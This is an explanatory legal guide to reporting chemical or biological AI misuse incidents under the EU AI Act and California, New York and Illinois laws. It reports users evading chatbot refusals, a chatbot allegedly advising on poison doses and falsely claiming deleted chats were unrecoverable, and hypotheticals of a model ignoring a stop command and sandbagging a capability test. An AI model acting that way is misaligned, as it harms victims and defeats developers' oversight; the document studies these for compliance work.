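# Reporting a chemical or biological AI misuse incident in the European Union, California and New York

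## The three laws and the companies they bind

Suppose a man dies of poisoning in Lyon, and the police find several weeks of conversation with a chatbot about the poison on the suspect's phone. The company that developed the model behind the chatbot (the trained program that composes the answers) may have to report the incident to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models; the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); and, from 1 January 2027, an office within New York's Department of Financial Services (the DFS office). Whether it owes all three reports or only one depends largely on the size of the harm. A single death can count as a "serious incident" in the EU, but the two state laws require a report of this kind of misuse only if it poses a risk to more than 50 people or to $1 billion of property.

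Incident reporting exists because no one party has all the information about such a case. The police and the hospital know about the victim, while the developer holds the account records and conversations and can check whether other users are attempting the same thing. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of California's statute, opens with legislative findings in which lawmakers explained that authorities need prompt word of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" so that they can respond in time if models acquire dangerous capabilities. Under the European duty, the provider must also tell the AI Office what measures might correct the problem.

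### Three laws and their starting dates

The European duty is the oldest of the three. Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, as worded in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. "Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, and The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists chemical and biological incidents among them. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, but the AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026.

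Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to NEMO's *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*. A misuse case in early 2027 involving a model from 2024 might therefore not trigger the mandatory European duty, so an incident team needs to know the model's release date as well as its size.

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the law, developers report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to Cal OES.

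Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she attached a memorandum objecting that the bill placed broad obligations on large models without being specific enough, and announcing that she and the legislature had agreed on changes. The amending bill, S8828, replaced the December text with one that follows California's law. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Anything written about the RAISE Act before spring 2026 is likely to describe provisions that never came into force.

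The replacement text, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, repeats California's definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident almost word for word. It sets a shorter deadline and requires developers to report to the DFS office. The office's official name is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The office opened its online portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers have to register there before the law takes effect.

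The printed bill has no transitional rule for an attack in December 2026 that the developer recognises only in January. New York's reporting period starts when the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. The cautious reading is that the developer must report such an attack, but the wording is unclear.

### Computing power and revenue

Each of these laws identifies the most powerful models by the number of operations used to train them, where an operation is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). California and New York set the threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10^26. The developer of a model that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train would therefore fall under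 the European duty but neither of the state ones.

The European threshold is also more flexible. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that a provider whose model exceeds it may still argue to the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics, and that the Commission can amend the criteria as the technology develops. Computing power is only one of two routes into the systemic-risk category. The other is designation by the Commission's own decision, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The state threshold is fixed by statute. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

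When measuring computing power, both states count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning (further training that adjusts an existing model) and other material modifications. On a plain reading, a start-up that slightly adapts someone else's very large model is still not covered, because a "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model. A business also does not become a developer by buying an ordinary AI application, as the National Law Review points out. If the poisoner in Lyon had used the start-up's app, the company that trained the underlying model would have to make any state report, and it might know nothing of the case until the start-up told it.

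Outsiders can do little to check any of these totals. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which the policy organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain objected that the most demanding European obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, such as those about computing use. California's lawmakers evidently saw the same problem, since the Department of Technology must consider in its yearly review whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

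Revenue matters only under the California and New York laws, which classify a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The duty to report incidents does not depend on that figure in either state.

| Duty | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer |
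| Warn a suitable authority of imminent danger to life | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer |
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large only | Large only |
| Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments to the transparency report | Large only | Large only |
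| Send the state regular summaries of risk from internal use | Large only | Large only |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | None | Large only |

The safety framework must cover, among other things, how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A smaller frontier developer therefore has to file the same incident reports as OpenAI but doesn't have to publish a plan for producing them. New York's penalty clause also names only large developers. Probably few companies are in this position, because training at this scale is very expensive, but a young company with a lot of investment and little revenue could be.

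### Where the model is available

All three laws can bind companies based elsewhere. The AI Act covers models placed on the EU market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* stresses that it excludes models still in research, development or prototyping before that point. An American company that offers its model in the EU is a provider under the Act, whether or not it charges for the model. If an employee misuses a model that the company has never released, the European reporting duty probably does not apply. The state laws do cover that case. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a frontier model, and both states' reporting forms must cover whether an incident was associated with internal use.

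New York's RAISE Act expressly applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". The location of the victim, the attacker or the company's headquarters does not matter. Read literally, the Act would cover the death in Lyon if New Yorkers can use the same chatbot and the event otherwise met the definition. A developer could avoid the Act only by keeping the model, and all work on it, out of the state. The Act also exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities, and Empire AI, a state-backed research consortium.

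SB 53 has no matching clause in its definitions or its reporting rules. Its text alone would require a frontier developer anywhere in the world to report to Cal OES. General American law determines how far California could enforce this against a company with no ties to the state. That limit makes no practical difference for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have their headquarters in San Francisco.

From 1 January 2027, frontier developers must also report incidents to Illinois. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires every frontier developer to report within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. The threshold is again 10^26 operations,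 and the four kinds of critical safety incident are the same. Developers must send the report to both the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (a single agency) and the state's Attorney General. A separate duty requires a warning within 24 hours where lives are in imminent danger. The Act is better known for a new requirement that large developers undergo a yearly independent audit, which begins in 2028. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as a "de facto national standard" for incident reporting by the leading developers.

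### Signing the Code of Practice, or not

Article 55 does not define "without undue delay" as a specific number of days, but the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines in days. That chapter concerns only the small number of providers whose models carry systemic risk. Independent experts drafted the Code, which was published on 10 July 2025. It is voluntary, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents it as a tool providers can use to demonstrate that they comply with the Act.

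As of 9 September 2026, 21 companies had signed the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which puts it in the same position as the others for incident reporting. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list of signatories. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* records that Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025. Some signatories probably have no model in the systemic-risk category, in which case the Safety and Security chapter gives them nothing to report.

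A non-signatory with such a model on the EU market must still comply with Article 55(1)(c) by tracking serious incidents, documenting them and reporting them without undue delay. It must also prove its compliance by some means other than the Code. UGGC Avocats add that the Commission has said it will subject non-signatories to stricter checks. A non-signatory avoids committing to the Code's specific deadlines, but this may be only a small advantage. The Commission could well use those deadlines to judge what delay is "undue", and a company that took three times as long would then have to justify the delay. This is a prediction about enforcement, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

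A developer should expect further questions from the Commission after its first report, even if it is a signatory. In November 2026 Uuk relayed a news report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, for more information about recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security practices.

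### Biological design models

Specialised biological design models matter for biological weapons, as chatbots do. They learn from data such as protein or DNA sequences and propose new ones. Most take far less computing to train than 10^25 operations, let alone 10^26. If someone misused one of these smaller models, even with serious results, its developer would not have to file any of the reports described so far.

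Lower thresholds would not by themselves close the gap. Under both state laws a frontier model must first be a "foundation model", which means that its developer trained it on a broad data set and designed it for generality of output, and that people can adapt it to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A model that does nothing but design proteins arguably fails that test however large it is. The European category has a similar requirement, since a general-purpose model must display significant generality. (If an attacker used a chatbot to operate the specialised tool, the chatbot's developer might still have something to report.)

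California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary. For now, under SB 53, a frontier developer "is encouraged, but not required" to report critical safety incidents that involve foundation models below the frontier threshold. Illinois adopted the same sentence, but New York's bill has no equivalent.

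The invitation is of little use for biology. It is addressed only to frontier developers, which excludes a university laboratory or small biotechnology company that makes only a protein model. It also covers only foundation models, and a narrow design tool may not be one. The drafting is a further problem, because each of the four kinds of critical safety incident refers to a frontier model, either directly or through the definition of catastrophic risk. Read literally, the definition excludes every incident with a smaller model. The legislature presumably meant developers to apply it by analogy, and on that basis a frontier developer could report a poisoning in which one of its smaller models played a central part. The small biotechnology company could still write to Cal OES through the channel that the statute opens to any member of the public, but Cal OES has no obligation to review those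 reports.

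## Finding out that a model was involved

A developer may find the first sign of misuse in its own records or hear of it from the police, a journalist, a customer or a competitor. Either way, someone has to connect a conversation with the model to a harm before the developer can decide whether it has to report the incident.

### Signs in the developer's own records

Developers use automated filters called classifiers to flag conversations that look dangerous. Employees then read these conversations and decide what to do. A case in Florida followed this sequence, although it involved a threat to shoot people rather than use a poison or pathogen. According to Zakon.kz's *Женщину арестовали после переписки с ИИ-ассистентом* (2026), which cites the arrest record, a woman told Anthropic's chatbot Claude on 26 September 2026 that she was about to attack a sheriff's office. The filters flagged her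 messages, Anthropic's staff read them and thought them serious enough to report to the police, and officers arrested her on 30 September.

A threat like that is recognisable from its wording, but a dangerous biology question often isn't, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may need the same answer. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out that a single request can look legitimate and still contribute to a dangerous larger project. Reviewers therefore have to look at the whole account, including the user's stated purpose and institution and any attempt to hide either.

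This produces many more suspicions than incidents. Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts with potentially concerning features in 30 days of activity, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Anthropic could not be certain whether the people behind them meant harm. At that rate, a review team would see more than 400 such efforts a year, and probably very few, if any, would meet a legal definition of a reportable event. The count also depends on how sensitive the filters are, and it doesn't show how much they missed.

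### Information from outside

Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must also look beyond their own systems for serious incidents. Measure 9.1 of its Safety and Security chapter requires them to consider the Code's suggested methods for monitoring models already on the market and to review other sources, such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases (collections of reported AI failures and harms).

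Signatories must make it easier for users, businesses that modify the model, businesses that build products on it, and any other third party to report to them or to the authorities. They only have to inform these groups of direct reporting channels "if available". On a literal reading, a company with no such channel has nothing to tell them about.

The measure also does not specify how often a company should search the news, or in which languages. A team that searched only in English could miss a poisoning covered only by a regional Portuguese newspaper, and the company could still fairly argue that it had complied. A narrow search can also delay the report, because the Code counts its deadlines from the day the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement.

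Companies that make DNA to order could also be a source of tips, since many check their customers and the sequences they request. But they don't see any chatbot conversations, so unless a customer mentions a chatbot, they have little reason to contact an AI developer. None of the cases described below is known to have started with such a tip.

Developers can also warn one another. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that Anthropic shared its findings on suspicious biological research with government authorities, AI safety organisations and industry partners. Such a warning could lead another developer to find the same person among its own users.

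### What developers publish about their procedures

Large developers must update their SB 53 safety frameworks at least once a year, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes. The leading companies vary widely in how much detail they give about how they respond to incidents.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its California framework and the public summary of its European one. It lists several ways OpenAI can learn of a possible incident: automated monitoring, employees, support tickets and reporting forms, regulators, the press, and reviews of activity on or off its platform. Staff then follow an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan to decide whether the event is a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know. Response teams contain the problem and investigate its root cause, scope and impact. OpenAI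 also works out whether any law requires a report and gathers the information for it.

In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI added that it has response leads, on-call rotations and thresholds for escalating a case. Its framework gives no time limit for any stage and describes the legal analysis last. OpenAI may well start that analysis earlier, which would be wise because a reporting period can begin while engineers are still looking for the cause.

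Google DeepMind has published much less. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no information about the company's framework for reporting serious incidents. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April, has no separate section on incident response and mentions incidents mainly as something the company learns from when it monitors models after release. The company also aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. That warning would be about what the model can do, whether or not anyone had misused it. Google may describe its incident procedure in another document.

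Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 covers its response to safety incidents, its capability tests and the protection of its models. The company's threat report of 10 September 2026 describes more concretely how it has handled suspected biological misuse.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's report described five biological cases from late 2025 to mid-2026, involving research on subjects such as bird flu, the group of viruses that includes smallpox, and toxins from venom. In May 2026 a classifier flagged a request for help with a grant application, according to Leong. The applicant, who had ties to a military research institute, wanted to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Claude refused, and the user tried to get around the refusal. Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases and used what it learned to improve its safeguards.

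Anthropic says the users were working scientists, some of whom had concealed their location or the purpose of their research. The company did not establish that any of them wanted a weapon. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* quotes it as saying it cannot "assert that they intended harm". Headlines about attempts to build biological weapons therefore overstate the evidence. Anthropic did not name the scientists or their institutions because the research might be legitimate, so outsiders cannot easily check its account.

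In October 2025, police in Charlotte, North Carolina, arrested a woman on suspicion of trying to murder her husband, James Gates, by putting drugs in his drinks. An officer alleged in an affidavit that she had used ChatGPT to research lethal drug combinations and several poisons, according to The Independent's *Woman used ChatGPT to research deadly drugs before trying to poison husband*. The affidavit also said that Gates had provided proof of a controlled substance in his drink. Prosecutors dropped the charges in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence.

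Gates sued OpenAI in November 2026. His complaint includes screenshots in which ChatGPT allegedly told his wife how much of a poisonous plant would be fatal and how to hide it, according to Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband*. OpenAI confirmed that it had banned the user and given information to police investigators. Its statement gives no date for either step, but in a reportable case, when the company learned of the poisoning could decide whether its report was late.

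OpenAI reportedly alerted the FBI to a 36-year-old farmer's ChatGPT conversations in Brazil before anyone was hurt, and the FBI passed the warning to Brazil's justice ministry, according to Vecherniy Bishkek's *В Бразилии фермера арестовали за обсуждение убийства сына с ChatGPT*, which cites the BBC. Police arrested the man on 19 June 2026. They allege that he discussed killing his eight-year-old son and searched for information about poisons, including ricin. They found four bottles of unidentified substances at his home.

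The man denies that he meant to hurt his son, and his lawyer says the conversations were not serious. He left custody on 13 August, after 54 days, because of delays in the investigation. Daily Pakistan's *Man arrested for Planning Son's Murder using ChatGPT* reported that he faced no formal charges and that investigators were still waiting for laboratory results. The police had grounds for concern, but the public evidence does not show that he had obtained a poison.

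### Reconstructing what happened

Suppose French police contact the developer about the suspect in the Lyon poisoning. The incident team first has to stop any routine deletion of the suspect's account data. The Code warns in a recital that companies may lose or overwrite relevant information before they learn of an incident. The team should save the conversations, the classifier's flags, the notes of any employee who reviewed the account, and a record of which safeguards were running.

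Signatories must keep the documentation they gather about serious incidents for at least five years. On a natural reading, this doesn't oblige them to store every user's conversations in case one later becomes relevant. Users may also be wrong about whether a company still holds conversations they deleted. In the Gates lawsuit, a handwritten note allegedly included a reminder to clear all conversations. ChatGPT allegedly told the wife that neither OpenAI nor a court order could retrieve her chat history, which was untrue, according to Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him*.

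The team then needs to link the account to the suspect. An email address or payment card may belong to someone else, and members of a household may share a device. The police can often establish who used the account more easily than the developer can, particularly if they have the suspect's phone. They may also find that the suspect used other accounts or another company's chatbot, in which case the developer's records would cover only part of the suspect's AI use.

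To reconstruct what the model supplied, investigators need its answers as well as the user's questions. Daily Pakistan reports that in the Brazilian case, OpenAI gave investigators the man's identity and details of his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. Legal experts said the complete conversation would be crucial for judging whether the chatbot had only answered him or had influenced the direction of the discussion. A signatory's final report under the Code must describe the outputs that led to a serious incident, the inputs that produced them and any safeguard that failed.

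If the original answers are missing, asking the model the same questions again is a poor substitute, because a chatbot's answers vary between attempts and the company may have changed or withdrawn the model. For example, OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model named in the Gates lawsuit, about nine months before Gates sued.

One account may also have used several models. Leong reports that Anthropic restricted some suspicious accounts to older, less capable models. The team should record which model gave each important answer, because the legal thresholds for computing power apply to models, not accounts.

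### Comparing the answers with other sources

Once the team knows what the model supplied, it has to work out how much of that the suspect could have found elsewhere. Both state laws exclude publicly accessible information, so this comparison can affect whether a report is due. The comparison also helps the team measure uplift, the added ability that the model gave the suspect.

The amount of uplift found depends on the baseline. OpenAI's framework defines the baseline for serious help to novices as unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before the current generation of chatbots. Google DeepMind likewise measures uplift against a world without generative AI. An investigator who used today's internet as the baseline would find less uplift, because people can now also consult other companies' models.

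The stricter comparison is defensible when a company is deciding whether to release a model. If an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is already available, releasing another adds little danger, and Google DeepMind considers this in its assessments. The argument is less convincing after an attack, because the attacker got answers from a particular model, even if another might have given the same ones.

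A chatbot can also provide help that public sources don't, even if every fact in its answer is public. For example, it can respond to a user's failed attempt by suggesting what went wrong. OpenAI counts accurate, detailed help as a sign of its second risk tier for these weapons if it resembles talking to an expert and a non-specialist would struggle to find it online. The team should therefore compare the whole exchange, including any troubleshooting, with the available sources.

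### Judging whether the help mattered

Even with complete logs, the team has to judge whether the suspect would have managed without the model. Hong and colleagues tested a general version of this question in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They recruited 153 novices to work in a wet laboratory, where people handle real biological materials. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, while the other could use the internet but not the models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed a whole series of tasks, the trial's main endpoint, compared with 6.6% of the other group.

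If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages amount to four people and five people, far too few to show that the models made no difference. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that AI access could plausibly have lowered the success rate by as much as nine percentage points or raised it by as much as six. A six-point rise would almost double the success rate.

About 19 in 20 people in the trial who had access to AI failed. This result is more useful to an incident team because it means that a long conversation about laboratory methods is weak evidence that the user could carry them out. But the trial measured an average across novices, and the model could have been decisive for the person under investigation even if it did little for most people. Investigators cannot observe how the Lyon suspect would have done without it.

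Models have also improved since mid-2025. Anthropic said in its September report that its models were "approaching or exceeding expert performance at challenging scientific tasks", as Scripps News quotes it. This is the company's own assessment, and the users in its five cases were trained scientists, so it doesn't show how much a novice would gain. No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. The earlier trial is also a poor guide to a simple poisoning with a plant or a medicine, which requires little laboratory skill.

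In a real case, the team would have to rely on circumstantial evidence. They could check whether the suspect bought materials before or after those materials appeared in the model's answers. If the suspect's notes repeated an unusual mistake from one of the answers, that would be strong evidence that the suspect had followed it. If the suspect's search history showed that they had already read the same information on a website, that would suggest they hadn't relied on the model for it.

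How much the model must have contributed depends on the law. The EU's definition includes harm that a model led to "directly or indirectly", while the California and New York definitions use "materially contribute". A signatory to the EU's Code doesn't need proof of causation before it reports, because the Code's deadlines also apply when it suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood".

### Where the developer sees nothing

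All of this assumes that the developer has some record of the conversation. If it has released the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine the model's output), anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer. Google DeepMind warns that releasing weights may also allow people to remove a model's safeguards. The developer would have no account to review or conversation to scan, so it would have to learn of an attack from the police or the press. Investigators who seized the computer would have to work out which model was on it, since someone might have modified or renamed the copy.

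Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the developer stores none of their data. This protects confidential information if someone breaks into the developer's systems, but the cybersecurity company Security Arsenal explains that it also leaves the developer with no logs from which to reconstruct what an attacker asked. A filter that runs while the model is answering might still raise an alarm, but staff would have no stored conversation to examine. The only record would be the customer's own logs, if the customer kept any.

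When people use a model through a reseller or another company's platform, the developer may see their requests but know only the platform's account, which serves many people. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic found that some requests in its biological cases came through a platform serving numerous life-science researchers, including virologists with civilian and military ties. Anthropic could detect the activity, but a developer in that position may need the platform's help to identify the person responsible. Measure 9.1 requires signatories to tell such businesses about any direct reporting channels, but it doesn't require the businesses to use them. A developer that wants more certainty would have to add terms to its contract, for example requiring the platform to keep user records and report suspected misuse promptly.

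## Testing an event against the California and New York definition

Once the incident team has worked out what the model supplied and who was hurt, it can compare the event with the legal definitions. California and New York share one, which lists four kinds of critical safety incident. For a chemical or biological event, a team can turn the list into four questions, leaving the hardest until last:

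1. Did someone access, alter or copy a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and did death or bodily injury result?
2. Did a loss of control of a frontier model cause death or bodily injury?
3. Did a frontier model deceive its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk?
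4. Did harm result from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the developer has to report the event. When someone misuses a model through an ordinary chat account, normally only the last question is relevant.

### Stolen weights, loss of control and deception

Suppose a thief copies a frontier model's weights, runs the copy on their own computers and follows its advice to poison one person, who recovers. The developer must report this in both states, because any bodily injury resulting from weight theft is enough, even a minor one. If the poisoner had got the same advice through a chat account, neither state would require a report, because the threshold for misuse is harm to more than 50 people.

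The victim's injuries are the same in both cases. The distinction makes more sense as a rule about security, since a developer can close an account but can't recall a stolen copy. By that reasoning, the theft alone should arguably be reportable, as it was in an earlier draft of SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, described a version in which developers would have had to report any unauthorised access to weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. Lawmakers had added the requirement of death or bodily injury by September.

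A user who talks a chatbot out of its safeguards has not accessed its weights, which stay on the developer's servers. Cases involving downloadable weights are harder to classify. The developer has authorised people to download the weights, but its licence may forbid them to remove the safeguards. Someone who does so anyway has arguably modified the weights without authorisation. If so, a single injury would trigger the duty to report. Lawmakers were probably thinking of hackers, so a court might well reject this argument.

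Neither state defines "loss of control". Suppose a frontier model is running equipment in an automated laboratory, ignores an instruction to stop, and releases fumes that put a technician in hospital. On a natural reading of the term, the developer must report this incident. If a user had told the model to release the fumes, it would have remained under the user's control, and one injured technician would not be enough to require a report.

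Deception is the only kind of critical safety incident that requires no actual harm. The model must do the deceiving, so a user who pretends to be a vaccine researcher doesn't count. A more likely case is a model that deliberately does badly in a test of its biological knowledge, leading its developer to release it with weaker safeguards. The exception for tests covers only those designed to elicit deception, and this one was designed to measure knowledge. The developer would probably have to report the behaviour if it showed that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

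Teams should check these questions against section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code, which contains the definitions that govern reports to Cal OES. SB 53 has a second set of definitions for deciding when the law protects employees who report dangers, reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. That set covers all foundation models, including those below the frontier threshold, and counts property damage after the theft of model weights. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses some of this wording when it describes reports to Cal OES.

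### The parts of a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of harm that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that costs more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property. The way a developer builds, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model must contribute materially to that harm. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things. The most relevant to chemical and biological misuse is giving someone "expert-level assistance" with the "creation or release" of a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon. The others are committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evading the control of its developer or user.

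An event must meet all of these requirements. Under SB 53, help with a weapon counts only if it comes with a risk of harm on the required scale. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, an explanatory article, lists help with a weapon and harm to 50 people as if either were enough.

Neither law defines **expert-level assistance**. The best evidence of what lawmakers meant comes from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis, written for a September hearing. It contrasts a search engine, which might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a frontier model that can combine the information and guide the user through making one. On that view, the phrase describes the kind of help a knowledgeable adviser gives. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, calls it "a relatively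 high standard". Teaching someone general chemistry would probably not meet that standard.

"Expert-level assistance" describes the help, not the person who receives it. A trained chemist can therefore receive such assistance, although it may be harder to show that it made any difference.

The state definition names only two stages, creation and release. The federal crime of possessing biological weapons, in section 175 of title 18 of the US Code, also covers acquiring, stockpiling, transferring and retaining them. Under the state definition, advice on where to release an agent would probably count as help with its release, but advice on destroying the evidence afterwards would not. Help with stealing an agent from a laboratory is a doubtful case, because the thief has neither created nor released anything.

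The states don't define **weapon** either. Federal criminal law is the obvious guide, although it doesn't bind a court interpreting a state reporting law. Under section 175, a biological agent or toxin is "for use as a weapon" if its holder has no protective, research or other peaceful purpose. Section 229F similarly defines a chemical weapon to include any toxic chemical unless the holder intends a permitted use and the type and quantity fit that use. On this approach, an ordinary industrial chemical becomes a weapon when someone intends to hurt people with it, but an accidental leak from a legitimate laboratory doesn't involve a weapon.

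The US Supreme Court took a narrower view in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond had spread chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was having an affair with her husband, and the woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The Court held that the federal chemical weapons offence did not cover this local assault. It relied heavily on its reluctance to let a federal statute take over crimes that states normally prosecute, a concern that has little relevance to a state's own law.

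The meaning of "weapon" hardly matters in the Lyon poisoning because there was only one victim. It would matter if someone poisoned the food at a wedding and left 60 guests seriously ill. The federal definitions suggest that poisoned food is a weapon, though the developer might argue that it isn't one in the ordinary sense.

The model must **materially contribute** to the harm, but it doesn't have to be the only or main cause. Gluck notes that New York dropped earlier language requiring the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and those activities to be a "substantial factor" in it. Both laws exclude harm that a model caused in combination with other software, but only if the model did not materially contribute. If an attacker used both a chatbot and a specialised design tool, the use of the second tool doesn't by itself exclude the harm from the definition for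 the chatbot's developer.

The risk must also have been foreseeable. A developer would struggle to argue that it wasn't if its published safety framework lists biological and chemical weapons among the dangers it tests for.

**A single incident.** The July draft of SB 53 referred to "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final version keeps only "a single incident", which suggests that lawmakers meant to exclude some series of connected attacks. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises this limit because a model could threaten hundreds of lives through separate channels at different times without any one incident being large enough to qualify. For example, if an attacker poisoned 20 people in each of three cities over a month, the developer could argue that there were three incidents of 20 people rather than one of 60.

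The event must kill or seriously injure **more than 50 people**. Exactly 50 victims is not enough, although some summaries give the threshold as "50 or more". Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would meet the threshold. Neither state defines "serious injury" for this purpose, and their existing laws set very different standards. California's workplace safety law counts an illness as serious if it requires a hospital stay for more than observation or tests. New York's Penal Law requires something closer to a substantial risk of death or long-lasting damage to health. A patient who spends two nights in hospital and recovers fully might count under the California test but not the New York one.

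An event can meet the definition by causing more than $1 billion in property losses. Property may be tangible or intangible, but neither state counts a fall in the value of a company's shares. The July draft referred to damage to "rights in money or property", but the final text omits money. Contaminated buildings and dead livestock should therefore count, while medical bills and lost wages probably don't. An attack on farm animals that hurt no people could still qualify if the losses were large enough.

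**Publicly accessible information.** The definition excludes risk from information that a model outputs if the public can find it "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. Another company's chatbot is a foundation model, so the exclusion doesn't apply just because that chatbot gives the same answers.

The exclusion's scope depends on the meaning of "form". A tailored set of instructions is arguably not substantially similar in form to the same facts scattered across 40 papers, and the committee's comparison with search engines supports that view. The exclusion also applies only to information, so a developer could not rely on it if a model helped an attacker by operating software or placing orders.

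### Must more than 50 people actually come to harm?

The largest uncertainty concerns the phrase "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Suppose a man gets expert-level help from a chatbot and releases a chemical weapon in a crowded concert hall. The device largely fails and three people die, though the attack could easily have killed hundreds.

On a strict reading, the developer has nothing to report, because a catastrophic risk materialises only when the attack has killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or done more than $1 billion in damage. On a broad reading, any harm is enough if the event carried a foreseeable risk of harm on that scale, so the three deaths are reportable.

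The strict reading follows the ordinary meaning of the words. We normally say that a risk has materialised when the feared harm happens, and the harm described in the definition is to more than 50 people. The rest of the definition also supports this reading. Lawmakers wrote "death or bodily injury" for weight theft and loss of control, so that one victim is enough, and they made increased risk enough for deception, but they did neither for misuse.

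The argument for the broad reading is that the word "harm" has no number attached. The figure of 50 appears only in the definition of a risk, so it applies to what might have happened. Lawmakers could have written "catastrophic harm" if they had wanted to require it. The strict reading also makes "harm resulting from" redundant, because the materialisation would already consist of the harm.

The purpose of the law supports the same conclusion, since both legislatures wanted prompt reports to alert authorities to emerging dangers. After an attack that kills 60 people, the authorities already know there is a problem. A developer's report would be much more useful after an attack that killed three, particularly if nobody else realised how dangerous it could have been.

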